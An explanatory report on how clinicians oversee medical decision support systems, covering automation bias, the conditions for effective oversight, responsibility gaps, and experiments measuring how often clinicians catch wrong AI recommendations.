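# Human Oversight of Medical Decision Support Systems and Designs That Prompt Clinicians to Reflect

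## What is a medical decision support system, and what does overseeing one involve?

A medical decision support system is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician a prediction, a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. For example, it might warn that two drugs interact badly or classify a mole from a photograph. The clinician, usually a doctor but sometimes a nurse or a physician assistant, still makes the decision, and hospitals rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes before they harm anyone. This job is called human oversight. It requires a person with the necessary authority to monitor the system, check its output and, where needed, override it by deciding to depart from its recommendation.

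Medical decision support systems go back to the 1970s. According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), the early ones connected poorly with other hospital systems, took a long time to use and often stayed inside universities. Current systems often run inside the electronic health record or the software doctors use to order drugs and tests, so clinicians get the advice while they are working on the patient's case. Sutton and colleagues divide a system into three parts: a base, which holds the data and the rules or statistical model; an inference engine, which applies them to one patient; and the screen or message that shows the clinician the result.

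### Four kinds of system

The most familiar kind of medical decision support system follows IF-THEN rules that people wrote. For example, a warning appears if a doctor prescribes a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated version for an experiment. As soon as the user entered the prescription, an alert showed a general warning, the details of the problem and a link to a standard drug reference. The user could then remove the drug, or override the alert by giving a reason.

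An image classifier has no such rules. Its developers give a learning algorithm many correctly labelled images, and the algorithm adjusts a model until the model's labels match. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) cites one system that judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is malignant, and another that predicts sight-threatening disease from an eye scan. Nobody wrote down the criteria, so a doctor who doubts the result cannot look them up.

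Risk predictors estimate what is about to happen to a patient. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), for example, screens for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers used five years of records from three hospitals to train a model that tracks a patient's measurements as they accumulate and raises an alert when the risk is high. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports a two-year evaluation at five hospitals, in which the system produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and 38% of those evaluated turned out to be sepsis. Comparable alert criteria at other hospitals had a hit rate below 20%.

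The newest kind is the language model, which takes a prose description of a case and generates text giving possible diagnoses, reasons for each, and tests to order next. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes experiments by Brodeur and colleagues in which an advanced model outperformed physicians on several diagnosis and treatment-planning tasks, including blinded second opinions on emergency-department cases. It also cites randomised studies in which doctors with access to a strong model did not necessarily make better decisions. Researchers therefore have to measure the accuracy of a model separately from the accuracy of the doctors who use it.

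Many systems attach an explanation to their output, such as which features (single items of patient data, like age or a symptom) influenced it most. For an image, the explanation may be a "saliency map" that highlights the areas that most influenced the result. When a model is opaque, the software produces the explanation separately, and it may not match the computation behind the answer, so the clinician has reason to check the explanation too.

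### How widely clinicians use them

Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend heavily on what counts as use. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Its headline figure of 81% combines the 72% who named at least one use of AI in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Much of this use is only loosely related to recommendations about a patient. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The doctors reported their own use, and nobody checked their answers against hospital systems.

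Usage logs suggest that clinicians' use of AI has grown since then. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study of 950,000 American clinicians on OpenEvidence, an AI service for looking up clinical information. The service had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of their queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and about 14% concerned diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that a November survey by Doximity found that more than half of US physicians use AI daily. Doximity sells software to doctors, so it has an interest in the result.

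British family doctors used AI more sparingly, at least in the summer of 2025. The Nuffield Trust's *AI* reports that 28% of 2,108 general practitioners used AI in clinical practice. Of the 597 who listed their tasks, 28% included clinical decisions, according to the Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*. That is roughly 8% of everyone surveyed.

All these surveys and logs concern AI, so they probably miss most of the older rule-based alerts that come with electronic prescribing. Lyell and colleagues ranked these alerts among the decision support that clinicians encounter most often. A doctor who reports not using AI may still dismiss a dozen drug warnings in a morning.

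### One recommendation, from data to decision

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about reflection machines, systems that question a clinician's decision instead of recommending one. It also gives a case that shows where a person can step in. The paper uses the case as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen.

A man of 40 has had low back pain for over a year. Physiotherapy has failed, he takes morphine, he cannot work and he feels depressed. His general practitioner refers him to an orthopaedic surgeon at a clinic that uses the Nijmegen decision tool for chronic low back pain. The man fills in questionnaires, and the tool applies formulae to his answers. Its developers derived these formulae from the results of earlier patients one year after treatment. The tool then shows the surgeon a set of bars for how likely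 this patient is to do well or badly with surgery, with a combined physical and psychological programme, and with no specialist treatment. The figure for surgery is 28%. The surgeon talks the answers through with him and sends him to the programme.

He becomes more positive there, but the pain stays. Then one of the programme's physiotherapists wonders whether he has spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal that holds the spinal nerves. The surgeon sees him again to check for stenosis, an MRI scan confirms it, and three months after an operation he has no symptoms.

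This could have been caught at several points, including the input. The man's pain spread to both legs after he had walked 500 metres and eased with rest. He leaned forward when walking and found downhill harder than uphill. These symptoms all fit stenosis, and a surgeon who compared his account with the questionnaire could have asked how much weight, if any, the formulae gave these symptoms.

Another was the number itself. A 28% chance of doing well after surgery does not rule surgery out. It implies that more than a quarter of patients with similar answers would benefit, and the useful question was whether this man was one of them. (For the same reason it is a little unfair to call the prediction wrong. A probability can be sound for a group while the decision that follows from it is bad for one member.)

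The surgeon had full authority to set aside the tool's prediction and order the scan first. Haselager and colleagues think the low figure made the surgeon less likely to do so, because it drew attention away from the symptoms that pointed to an operation.

The last chance to catch the problem came after the decision. The physiotherapist noticed it but could only raise the question and send the man back. Haselager and colleagues expect correcting decisions this way to get harder as physician assistants, who know less about when surgery is appropriate, take over the non-surgical consultations.

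### In the loop, on the loop and under it

Writers on oversight describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and something happens as a result. A clinician in the loop takes part in each decision. The surgeon was in the loop because the man stayed where he was until the surgeon decided. A clinician on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself, and intervenes when necessary. Challen and colleagues imagine insulin pumps and ventilators that algorithms would adjust directly from sensor readings. A nurse monitoring several such ventilators would be on the loop. People disagree about how much clinical action should be delegated to software in this way.

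Authors do not use the two terms consistently. Haselager and colleagues place a doctor who approves or rejects each recommendation "on the loop", though that doctor is "in the loop" by the definitions just given. It is safer to ask of any oversight proposal whether the system can act without the person and whether the person sees every case. With TREWS, a clinician is supposed to evaluate each alert, but a patient who triggers no alert gets no such review.

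Haselager and colleagues, citing a 2018 article by the legal scholar H. Y. Liu, warn that people may end up "under" the loop, formally approving the system's output without real thought. Such oversight is nominal because it would not catch an error. It is also hard to detect from outside, since the patient's file contains the same recommendation and signature whether the doctor spent ten minutes on the case or two seconds.

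### The ways a check can fail

Part of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Psychologists named it before medicine took an interest, and the idea comes largely from research on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means that users rely on the machine's answer instead of carefully looking for and weighing the information themselves.

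The two resulting kinds of error are commission errors, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how both can arise in one sitting. Medical students prescribed a list of drugs for an imaginary patient, and one drug on each list was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, the software raised no alert about the dangerous drug and a false one about a safe drug. Prescribing the dangerous drug was then an omission error, and withholding the safe one because of the false alert was a commission error.

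Omission errors are the harder of the two to oversee, because there is no recommendation to check. In the evaluation, TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases. It gave no alert for the other 18%, so clinicians could have caught those only by suspecting sepsis themselves.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation. Researchers can count these acts, but they have to infer automation bias, which is a tendency. A doctor may accept bad advice because they would have made the same mistake alone, so Lyell and colleagues also had every student work through some scenarios without alerts and compared the errors.

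Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the terms for these errors to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley, who separated the "misuse" of automation, which includes overreliance, from its "disuse". Disuse occurred even in a short experiment with highly relevant warnings, where the students overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of the scenarios in which the software worked properly.

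| What the system does | Clinician goes along with it | Clinician does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Gives correct advice | Sound decision | Disuse: correct advice rejected |
| Gives wrong advice | Commission error (overreliance) | Justified override |
| Raises no alert although there is a problem | Omission error | Clinician finds the problem unaided |

The right-hand column shows why a count of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. The count doesn't distinguish overrides that correct the system's mistakes from overrides that add new ones.

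### When the system itself is at fault

Unlike an output that is wrong for one patient, some faults affect everyone who passes through the system, and these are much harder to see from the bedside. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to ensure that patients were vaccinated after removal of the spleen, which leaves people open to serious infections. The alert depended on an entry in the patient's problem list. Researchers found that 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy" had no such entry, so the alert could not appear for them and clinicians had no faulty advice to question. The remedy was a second piece of software to repair the problem lists.

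Models that learn from data can also fail systematically in other ways. Challen and colleagues mention an eye-scan system that worked well on images from one make of scanner but badly on images from another until its developers corrected for the difference. They also cite a model for predicting acute kidney injury that gave more false alarms over the years as the condition became less common.

The best-known example is probably the Epic Sepsis Model, which health systems in many countries installed. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. That fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from signs in the record that doctors were already worried, and in practice it missed two-thirds of cases.

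A doctor on a ward could override that model's false alarms all day and have no way of knowing how many cases it misses. Each override would correct one patient's care but leave the software unchanged for the next. Someone can measure the rate of missed cases only by comparing the system's output with what turned out to be wrong with a long run of patients, including all those without an alert.

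## What separates effective oversight from a formality?

To oversee a decision support system effectively, a clinician needs at least five things: the power to change the outcome, the information to judge it, time and attention, competence, and a motive to intervene. Lacking just one can make oversight a formality, even when the other four are in place. For example, a doctor who overrides false sepsis alarms all day has the authority to act and presumably wants to help, but cannot know how many cases the software misses.

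### Five clinicians, each missing one thing

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist reviews the doses that a program recommends and notices one that is far too high for a patient with failing kidneys. The pharmacist clicks "disagree", but this only files a comment for a committee that meets once a month, and the order goes to the ward anyway. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such a button a "pseudo-option" because it seems to give influence over the system but makes no relevant difference. The pharmacist could still protect the patient by phoning the ward, but that would not make the button useful.

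Oversight can also fail because the overseer lacks information. The eye-scan system described earlier did badly on images from one make of scanner. If a specialist approved its referrals from a list of names and recommendations, without seeing the images or the make of scanner, they would have the power and the time to stop any referral but could not tell which ones to stop. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding a system's inputs can matter as much as understanding its outputs.

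A radiologist who can open every scan and knows how to read it, but has only 20 seconds for each, will miss a tumour that takes a minute to find. Attention can also lapse when there is enough time. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A nurse watching ventilators that adjust themselves could be in the same position. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) do not count mistakes made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias.

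The back-pain clinic example illustrates why clinicians need competence to oversee a system effectively. Haselager and colleagues worried about physician assistants taking over consultations there. Suppose a physician assistant hears that the man's pain spreads to both legs and eases with rest, has time to think about it, and is allowed to order a scan. If the assistant never learned to recognise spinal stenosis, they will still send him to the rehabilitation programme.

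Clinicians need to know the software as well as the medicine. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) compare two clinicians with access to the same validated system. One works in a hospital that trains and supports its staff in evaluating the output, while the other works in a hospital that does not do so adequately. They argue that demanding the same of both may be unreasonable.

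Clinicians may lack a motive to override a system, as with NarxCare, American software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Pozzi on physicians who want to prescribe outside its recommendations. They can, but they risk being known as "overprescribers" and even losing their licence. A doctor may therefore follow the score even when they see that it is misleading for a patient in severe pain. The same paper cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable but preferred to use them because this made their decisions less risky for themselves.

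### How published accounts divide the conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if four conditions hold, each of which is necessary for reducing risk reliably: causal power (some action by the overseer would avert the harm), epistemic access (the overseer knows enough about the situation, including that action), self-control (the overseer can choose the action and follow through) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to do so).

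| What the clinician needs | Sterz and colleagues | Tambone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Causal power | Authority |
| Information | Epistemic access | Information |
| Time and attention | Attention falls under self-control; time pressure undermines access and power | Time |
| Competence | No separate condition | Training |
| Motive to intervene | Fitting intentions | Not listed; "independence" comes closest |

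Sterz and colleagues leave out competence because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, and their other conditions already cover this. That is fair as a definition, but hospitals have a practical reason to consider competence separately, since a better screen would help the eye specialist but not the physician assistant.

The omission of motive from Tambone and colleagues' list seems more serious, because a hospital could provide everything on the list and still punish doctors who override the system. Managers can affect doctors' intentions but cannot guarantee good ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to research on job design and suggests that motivating work makes the right intentions more likely.

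All these lists are weakened by the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave it vague on purpose, because overseeing an insulin pump and overseeing an appointment scheduler require different amounts of knowledge. But sufficient knowledge presumably means enough to catch the errors that matter, and the only way to know whether clinicians have it is to test whether they catch those errors. The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why a check failed than for certifying that one works.

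### Meaningful human control

A different standard comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and intended it to apply to other areas too, including healthcare. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little.

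They set two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software lie between the person and the result. The system must behave differently if the facts or the relevant people's reasons change in a way that matters. One of their examples is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were right until it was shown a husky in the snow. The Epic Sepsis Model, which relied on doctors' own suspicions, had a similar fault.

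The *tracing* condition is that the system's actions should be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. This person must:

- (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

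The same person has to meet both parts.

When the surgeon saw a 28% chance of success from surgery and sent the man to the programme, the "system" was the tool and the surgeon together. The relevant reasons include relieving this man's pain and sparing him a pointless operation. Tracking holds if a relevant difference in his symptoms would have led to a different decision. If the formulae ignore how his legs feel when he walks, only the surgeon can make the decision respond to it. A surgeon who accepts the recommendation has done this only if they went back to the symptoms first.

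The surgeon surely knows that the patient may blame them, so part (b) of the tracing condition holds. Part (a) depends on whether the surgeon understands that 28% describes patients with similar answers, not this man in particular. The developers may understand this but assume that individual cases are the surgeon's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and overconfident military commanders, and conclude that nobody there satisfies tracing.

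Tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. A developer who understands the tool and accepts being answerable for it could satisfy the condition while the surgeon signs without thinking. As far as tracing goes, then, meaningful human control is compatible with nominal oversight at the bedside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use the example of a pilot to argue that users should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do before they rely on it. Designers must not make that check unduly difficult. For a surgeon, this would mean asking, before the first patient arrives, what the formulae leave out.

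The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found no consistent set of conditions for meaningful human control in the health AI literature, although tracing appeared in 17 of the records and tracking in 12.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

If nobody meets the tracing condition and a patient comes to harm, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) sets out the reasoning. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people trace the error to its designers, or sometimes its owners, because the designers and owners control how it operates. A machine that learns from experience may do things nobody programmed it to do. Society must then either accept that no one is responsible for some of what these machines do, or give up their benefits.

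Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four. Applied to a missed cancer, they might look like this:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves the blame.
- **Moral accountability:** nobody can explain to the patient why it happened.
- **Public accountability:** the hospital or regulator cannot explain it to the public.
- **Active responsibility:** nobody knew beforehand that it was their job to prevent it.

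The division matters because fixing one gap may leave another open. For example, a good record of how the model works might let a hospital explain the error without making anyone culpable for it.

In medicine, the physician makes the final decision and so would seem to bear the responsibility. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues (2025) accept part of this argument in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*. They write that decision support does not create a standard responsibility gap, because the software does not decide alone. But responsibility requires both knowledge and control. A physician can interpret an opaque output only to a limited extent, cannot argue with it as with a colleague, and had no say over the data that went into the model.

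Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Tigard holds that no gap remains once the concepts are clear, and List suggests that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports two more practical replies. One is that gaps arise only if designers let them, so designers should take responsibility in advance. The other is that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control become responsible by choosing to do so. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and splits it into two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

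Others accept that responsibility gaps are real and try to fill them. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that people take the responsibility on themselves and share it. One of its cases is a "deferential radiologist" who faces an uncertainty that nobody can remove.

The reply about deployment seems the strongest for hospitals, since somebody always decides to install the software. List's suggestion is harder to apply because a risk score, unlike an organisation, cannot apologise or pay compensation. But the person who chose the software may be a manager whom the patient never meets. The greater danger may be that someone other than the person responsible takes the blame.

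### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that second person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The pharmacist with the useless button would be in a moral crumple zone if the hospital disciplined them for the overdose. Tambone and colleagues also warn against looking for a single human "last mile" to carry all the accountability.

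The account by Sterz and colleagues helps show why this is unfair. They define a person as morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. An effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. So a hospital that denies its overseers power or information makes their oversight ineffective and also removes the grounds for blaming them. Overseers' own feelings seem to fit this account. In an experiment involving a drone crash, described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

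Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, try to put a number on a person's causal contribution:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's choice, Y is the system's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the share of uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once we know the output. Suppose a system flags half of all cases. A doctor who follows it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags the case, scores 0.47. At 99% the score falls to 0.08, and a doctor who always follows it scores zero.

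In two laboratory experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual contribution and with how responsible they felt. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person working with a far more capable system will contribute little to the outcome, even if their formal role is major. However, the score is also zero for a doctor who examines every patient carefully and happens to agree with the system each time, although this doctor might have caught an error if there had been one.

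### Is it wrong to defer to a machine?

A clinician who has power, information and time may still follow the system after seeing that the evidence points against it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias. They imagine a radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices the nodule's spiky edges and the patient's long history of smoking, both well-known warning signs, but trusts the software more and discharges the patient without follow-up. In weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence, the clinician never checks.

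Their main moral argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should leave decisions about a person's life or basic wellbeing entirely to a machine, because respect for that person requires human moral judgement.
2. Hospitals keep a clinician in the loop to supply this judgement, so the clinician has a duty to exercise it and to answer for the decision.
3. Answering for a decision means giving reasons that bear on the particular case, such as the shape of the nodule.
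4. A clinician who follows the system against the evidence replaces those reasons with a reason about the system, namely that it is usually right.
5. When the stakes are high, that reason is not enough on its own.
6. The clinician has therefore failed in the duty, despite being in the loop.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that deference can undermine the clinician's autonomy. A radiologist who is confident that the nodule is suspicious but defers to the system and discharges the patient acts against their own belief. They admit that this argument does not apply to a radiologist who is unsure and trusts the system more than their own judgment, since deferring is then consistent with what that radiologist believes.

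They accept that deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot verify in a reasonable time. Still, premise 5 looks too strong, because deference is common in ordinary medicine.

For example, a doctor may expect a patient's potassium to be normal when the laboratory reports that it is dangerously high. The doctor believes the laboratory, mainly because it is usually right, and nobody would call this a moral failure. It helps that the doctor knows the reading can be falsely high if red blood cells burst in the sample and release potassium. Laboratories check for this and note it when they find it, so the doctor can repeat the test.

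A family doctor who follows a cardiologist's advice against their own hunch also relies on someone else's track record. But the doctor can ask the cardiologist whether a symptom that worries them changes the advice. The cardiologist has thought about this patient and is accountable for the advice, so a human has still judged the case, as premise 1 requires.

These comparisons suggest that deference is hard to defend when the clinician has evidence the system did not take into account, or knows that one of its weaknesses applies to the case. The radiologist should not have followed the lung software if it never received the smoking history. But if the software had already weighed both warning signs, and does so more accurately than radiologists, the radiologist's doubts add much less and following the software may be best for the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach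 and colleagues in which deferring sometimes helped experts. Pathologists dropped their own estimate for the AI's in 67 of 560 cases, and 29 of those switches improved accuracy.

Another of their examples fits the narrower conclusion well. A loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows the scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but accepts its high-risk label because the system has generally been accurate. Ignoring a known weakness would also be a mistake with a laboratory test.

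Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines and "defeaters" as remedies. A defeater is a signal within the system that gives the user a reason to doubt a particular output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the output, like the laboratory's note about burst cells. A rebutting defeater offers evidence for a different answer, such as blood results that fit condition B when the system has recommended a diagnosis of condition A. Too many defeaters would overload clinicians, who might start dismissing them by habit. The right number is still an open question and probably varies by task.

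### When clinician and system disagree

A clinician who doesn't defer to the system has a conflict to resolve. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) distinguish three kinds of conflict, using the example of a physician and a system that both assess patients for breast cancer. The first is a mistake, such as the physician writing down the wrong information about earlier treatment. The second is a malfunction, such as the system misreading the images and classifying a patient without symptoms as close to death. Both of these end once someone finds the error. Only the third is a real disagreement, in which the physician sees no cancer, the system detects an early one, and neither has made an obvious error.

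For such a disagreement to be meaningful, they propose conditions that amount to the following:

- Both diagnoses are at least reasonable, and the physician accepts the limits of their own knowledge.
- The physician can understand enough about how the system reached its result to see it as an assessment of the evidence.
- The physician makes the final decision, without pressure from the prospect of blame for disagreeing and being wrong.
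- A physician who rejects the system's diagnosis has reasons for doing so, as they should when rejecting a colleague's second opinion.

The requirement that the physician understand the result would be hard to meet with many image classifiers. Kempt and colleagues soften it by letting a surprising result count if the physician deliberately ordered the analysis. That seems too generous, since ordering a test does not make its result easier to assess. The comparison with a colleague is also imperfect because, as Ammeling and colleagues note, a system cannot exchange arguments.

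Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding, even when they should. Kempt and colleagues insist that a physician's duty to give reasons for an override is ethical and does not come from the system having greater authority, but a busy doctor facing a compulsory text box may not notice the difference.

Their view of blame also adds to the pressure to agree with the system. If two physicians make the same wrong diagnosis and only one consulted a system, they think that one deserves less blame, though both remain responsible. This is plausible, but it means clinicians are blamed less for an error they share with the system than for one they make alone. A hospital could reduce the pressure by asking clinicians to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, though this would create more paperwork for everyone.

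## How often do clinicians catch a wrong recommendation?

In experiments, clinicians have caught from about a fifth to more than four fifths of the wrong recommendations they received. They caught the most when the error was obvious, such as a dangerous dose of a familiar drug, and far fewer when the task was hard and the wrong answer looked as plausible as the right one.

In most of these experiments, researchers pick cases with a known answer, plant errors in the advice and count how often participants still get the answer right. Planting errors is practical because a good system may make too few to study in a short session. To tell how many of the wrong answers are due to the advice, researchers also need answers that participants gave without it. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues included such answers, but the best-known experiment in the field did not.

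### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The category isn't a diagnosis, but it helps decide what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system and controlled when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

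| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got most of the images wrong. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment, Dratsch said the effect on highly experienced readers was surprising. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which would tend to mean extra tests for women who did not need them.

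These figures probably overstate how often the suggestions changed a radiologist's mind. Even with correct suggestions, the readers missed the right category about one time in five, and nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 images unaided. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than spotting a cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for anyone. Sánchez considers the experiment good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not an estimate of how often it sways them in routine screening.

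A smaller experiment that Sánchez describes includes the missing comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These misses were omission errors. The readers and images were the same in both conditions, so the absence of a prompt seems to have led the readers to miss nearly half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set of cases.

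Experience may protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that found 13 studies distinguishing correct from incorrect advice, cites two in which experts were harder to mislead. Experience therefore seems to offer some protection, but given Dratsch and colleagues' results, relying on it would be risky.

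### A system that gets worse during use

In all these experiments, the system was about as reliable at the end of the main set of cases as at the start. A real system can work well for months and then fail because of a technical fault, a change in the patients or a cyberattack. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure to see whether doctors would notice.

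The researchers asked 48 people to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones and classify each as normal or abnormal. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked. They also saw two visual displays of the sound, the patient's sex and age group, and the place on the chest where the recording came from. An AI tool gave a verdict on each recording. According to the instructions, the tool had learned from 8,425 recordings and was 96% accurate in validation, recognising 97% of abnormal sounds and 89% of normal ones. In reality, the researchers had edited its verdicts by hand so that they became less reliable over four stages of ten recordings each.

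| Stage | Share of AI verdicts that were right | Planted errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above the AI's 60%, below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above the AI's 50%, below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58% |

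The figures for unaided accuracy come from the 24 participants, half of the total, who had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's verdict. They could then change their answer. Requiring an initial answer is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes users think before they see or accept advice. The other 24 participants saw the verdict before they heard the recording.

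The unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four stages, and a pilot study had matched the recordings for difficulty, so the fall in accuracy came mainly from the AI. Participants resisted the AI to some extent and were more accurate than it in stages 2 to 4, but they would have done better still without it.

Stage 4 gives the clearest catch rate. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer was a caught error. Participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anyone who realized the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer each time.

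After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Stage 4 contained an extra clue, because the sound and the pictures came from different recordings. Participants' average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which left them roughly neutral (3) about a tool that was wrong every time.

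A doctor can therefore override a system repeatedly without concluding that it is broken, because each override looks like an ordinary difference of opinion about one patient. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a malfunction may receive no reports even while they are correcting more than half of the system's errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should also look for malfunctions themselves, with tools that monitor results across many patients.

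The researchers had expected participants who answered before seeing the AI's verdict to do better. In stage 4, those participants got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the verdict first. That gap alone could be due to chance, since scores varied widely within each group and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap at about 1.75 standard errors. The difference between the groups did change significantly across the four stages, but overall the two groups performed about equally well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that answering first does harm, but it doesn't support this version of cognitive forcing either. Other versions and other tasks may give different results.

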